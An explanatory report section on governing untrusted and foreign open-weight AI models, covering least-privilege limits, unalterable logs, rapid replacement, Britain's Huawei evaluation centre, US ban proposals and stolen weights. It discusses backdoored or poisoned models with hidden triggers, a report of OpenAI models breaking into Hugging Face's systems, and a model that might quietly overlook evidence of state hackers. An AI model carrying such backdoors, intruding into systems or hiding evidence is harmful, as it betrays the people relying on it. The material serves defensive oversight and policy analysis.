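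A model with tools needs limits on what it can do, because its commands may run before anyone reads them. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its job requires. An agent that sorts invoices, for instance, needs to read one folder and write to one table. It doesn't need to delete files, send email or make payments. If it occasionally has to request a payment, the requests will be few enough for a person to read each one properly before approving it.

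These limits have to be in the surrounding software, where the model can't change them. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, who argues that safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model", including its permissions and sandboxes. This applies to any model, but it matters more when the holder can't establish what is in the weights and so has little else to rely on.

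Logs should record every prompt, answer and command, along with the checksum of the model that was running, and the model should have no way to alter them. Logs rarely prevent the first failure, but if researchers discover a trigger a year later, the holder can search the logs for it and find out which answers to distrust.

The last safeguard is being able to replace the model quickly. DoorDash's estimates suggest that the time this takes depends heavily on how deeply a company has built the model into its systems. A company can make replacement easier by keeping a second model ready and occasionally switching to it for a day. The two should be built on different base models, because products with different names may share a base model and its faults.

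Companies also have a commercial reason to prepare. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Neither change would disable a copy a company already has, but the company might never get a better one.

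### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain spent more than a decade examining products from Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker it didn't fully trust. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the government. Huawei owned the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products the centre examined.

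The centre had far better access than the holder of a captured model could expect. Huawei gave it source code, the readable instructions that engineers use to build software, and supplied equipment on request. The staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, the centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020 and produced 30 reports that year despite the pandemic. Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

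The oversight board included officials, telecoms companies and Huawei. Its report for 2015–16, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* offered "only limited assurance" of this.

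One reason was that the centre could not confirm that the source code it read matched the code running in British networks. Without such a match, which engineers call binary equivalence, even a perfect review might concern the wrong program. Huawei also relied on another company's old operating system, which was due to lose normal support in 2020.

In 2019 the board reported further serious faults in Huawei's engineering but did not blame them on the Chinese state, according to Li and Soo in the South China Morning Post. In its next report, the board discussed a flaw of "national significance" and expressed no confidence that Huawei could complete its improvement plan, according to Converge Digest.

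The HCSEC Oversight Board says that in 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability HCSEC had reported and achieved binary equivalence for eight product builds, as planned. About a quarter of the circuit boards affected by the old operating system still needed work, and HCSEC's new findings showed "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software.

The board could give only limited assurance, mainly because of poor engineering, and it became less confident as the centre looked more closely. It did not publicly report finding a backdoor. Poor engineering can be just as dangerous as a backdoor, since a foreign intelligence service or a criminal can use an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one.

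In January 2020 the government decided to let Huawei keep a limited role in Britain's networks, with the centre's work as one of the conditions. In May the United States tightened its sanctions, which threatened Huawei's supply of chips. The NCSC was concerned that the centre could not provide enough assurance about products affected by the change. In July the government announced that operators would have to stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. A 2021 law let ministers enforce such decisions, and in October 2022 they issued binding instructions to operators.

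The government's official reason for the July decision was therefore a change in Huawei's supply chain. Technical scrutiny informed the decision without settling it, and pressure from Washington and the government's own MPs probably also played a part.

An assessor of a model faces a harder task than the centre did. Weights have no readable source code, and the closest equivalent to a binary equivalence check would be to repeat the whole training run and see whether it produced the same model, but only the developer has the data and code to do that. The developer of a captured model also won't fix any faults the assessor finds. The assessor's one advantage is that a downloaded model stays the same until its holder replaces it, whereas Huawei kept releasing new versions.

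### Bans, standards and hosting at home

The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China want to exclude Chinese models from sensitive work before companies come to depend on them. The committees compare the models to Huawei equipment in the United States. Congress was warned about Huawei in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove its equipment. The committees argue that models will be even harder to trace and remove.

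Their 12 recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny describes the waiver process for the federal bar as narrow. Smalley lists other recommendations, including a standard for recording where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, and an American programme to develop open-weight models. A bill of materials would be useful with or without a ban, because a company can't replace a model it doesn't know it has. Cursor's customers had no such list.

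Booz Allen also recommends a ban for government and critical infrastructure, arguing that models should be proved trustworthy before they are deployed there. Taken literally, that standard would exclude American models too, because nobody can yet prove that any large language model has no backdoor. The argument is stronger if it is about the supplier. American authorities can question an American developer's staff, demand its training records and prosecute it, which gives the developer a strong reason not to plant a backdoor.

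In *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that a general ban could not work, because people can download DeepSeek and Qwen from dozens of sites, and that it would also catch thousands of adapted models whose makers have no connection to China's security services. He proposes minimum security standards for models that American cloud companies distribute, and a requirement that services disclose where they process users' data. Federal contractors would face a stricter rule against using models that process data on servers that are in hostile countries or accessible to them.

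That stricter rule would still let a contractor run Qwen on its own server in Virginia, but the House proposal would generally require a waiver. Fedasiuk's rule would stop data from reaching China, while the House proposal would also protect against flaws in the model itself. Fedasiuk admits that "no certification can guarantee the absence of a backdoor". His minimum standards rely partly on tests of how easily a model can be jailbroken, which don't measure sabotage. He expects the standards to exclude many Chinese models in practice, so his position is closer to a ban than it first seems.

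*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) opposes an outright ban on these models because they are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful in cybersecurity. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the real attack commands it needed to analyse. It instead ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so no sensitive data left the company. The model helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days.

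This was a sensible use of an unverified model because the investigators had the original records and could check important conclusions against them. It would have been riskier if they had suspected a Chinese state hacking group. Some Chinese models refuse to help detect such groups, and a model that quietly overlooked the evidence would be worse than one that refused.

Even the House chairmen accept part of the case for running Chinese models on American servers. Their committees say this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China, according to IANS. In a July letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen also recognised that companies may choose these models for their ability, lower cost and flexibility. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI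 race* (2026) describes legislation that would rely more on persuasion, promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones.

The case for exclusion is strongest for critical systems, where a fault could do great damage before anyone noticed. It is much weaker for proofs, offline analysis and other work that people can check. A rule based only on a model's nationality would treat a model writing proofs on an isolated machine the same as an agent with access to a ministry's email. It would also do nothing about an American model trained on poisoned data, or about criminals abroad who use Chinese models for hacking.

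### When the weights are stolen

A private laboratory that downloads an openly published model only has to follow the model's licence. If someone offers the laboratory stolen weights, even studying them could be illegal, although study is technically among the safest uses.

Unpublished weights will usually qualify as a trade secret, which is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can be liable just for acquiring a trade secret if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. European Union law has a similar rule. A court can order the company to stop using the secret and pay damages. Knowingly receiving stolen trade secrets for commercial gain can also be a crime in the United States, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Training a new model on the stolen model's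 answers probably wouldn't avoid liability, because the company would still be using the secret to make the new model.

The safest response is to refuse the files without opening them and call a lawyer. In 2006, when people offered PepsiCo confidential Coca-Cola documents, PepsiCo told Coca-Cola, which called in the FBI. The legal position is less clear after a public leak. Weights that thousands of people have downloaded may no longer count as secret, but the owner might still claim copyright, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights.

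States have more freedom. American trade-secret law exempts otherwise lawful activity by government bodies, and no general treaty bans spying in peacetime. In war, an army may usually keep and use captured enemy military equipment, presumably including a computer with a model on it.

That freedom doesn't automatically extend to a state's companies. In 2015 the United States and China each pledged not to steal trade secrets through hacking to give their companies a commercial advantage, though officials in each country have since accused the other of cyber theft. An intelligence agency could therefore study a rival's stolen model to judge a military threat, but a private laboratory that received the weights from the agency could face lawsuits in any country where it does business.
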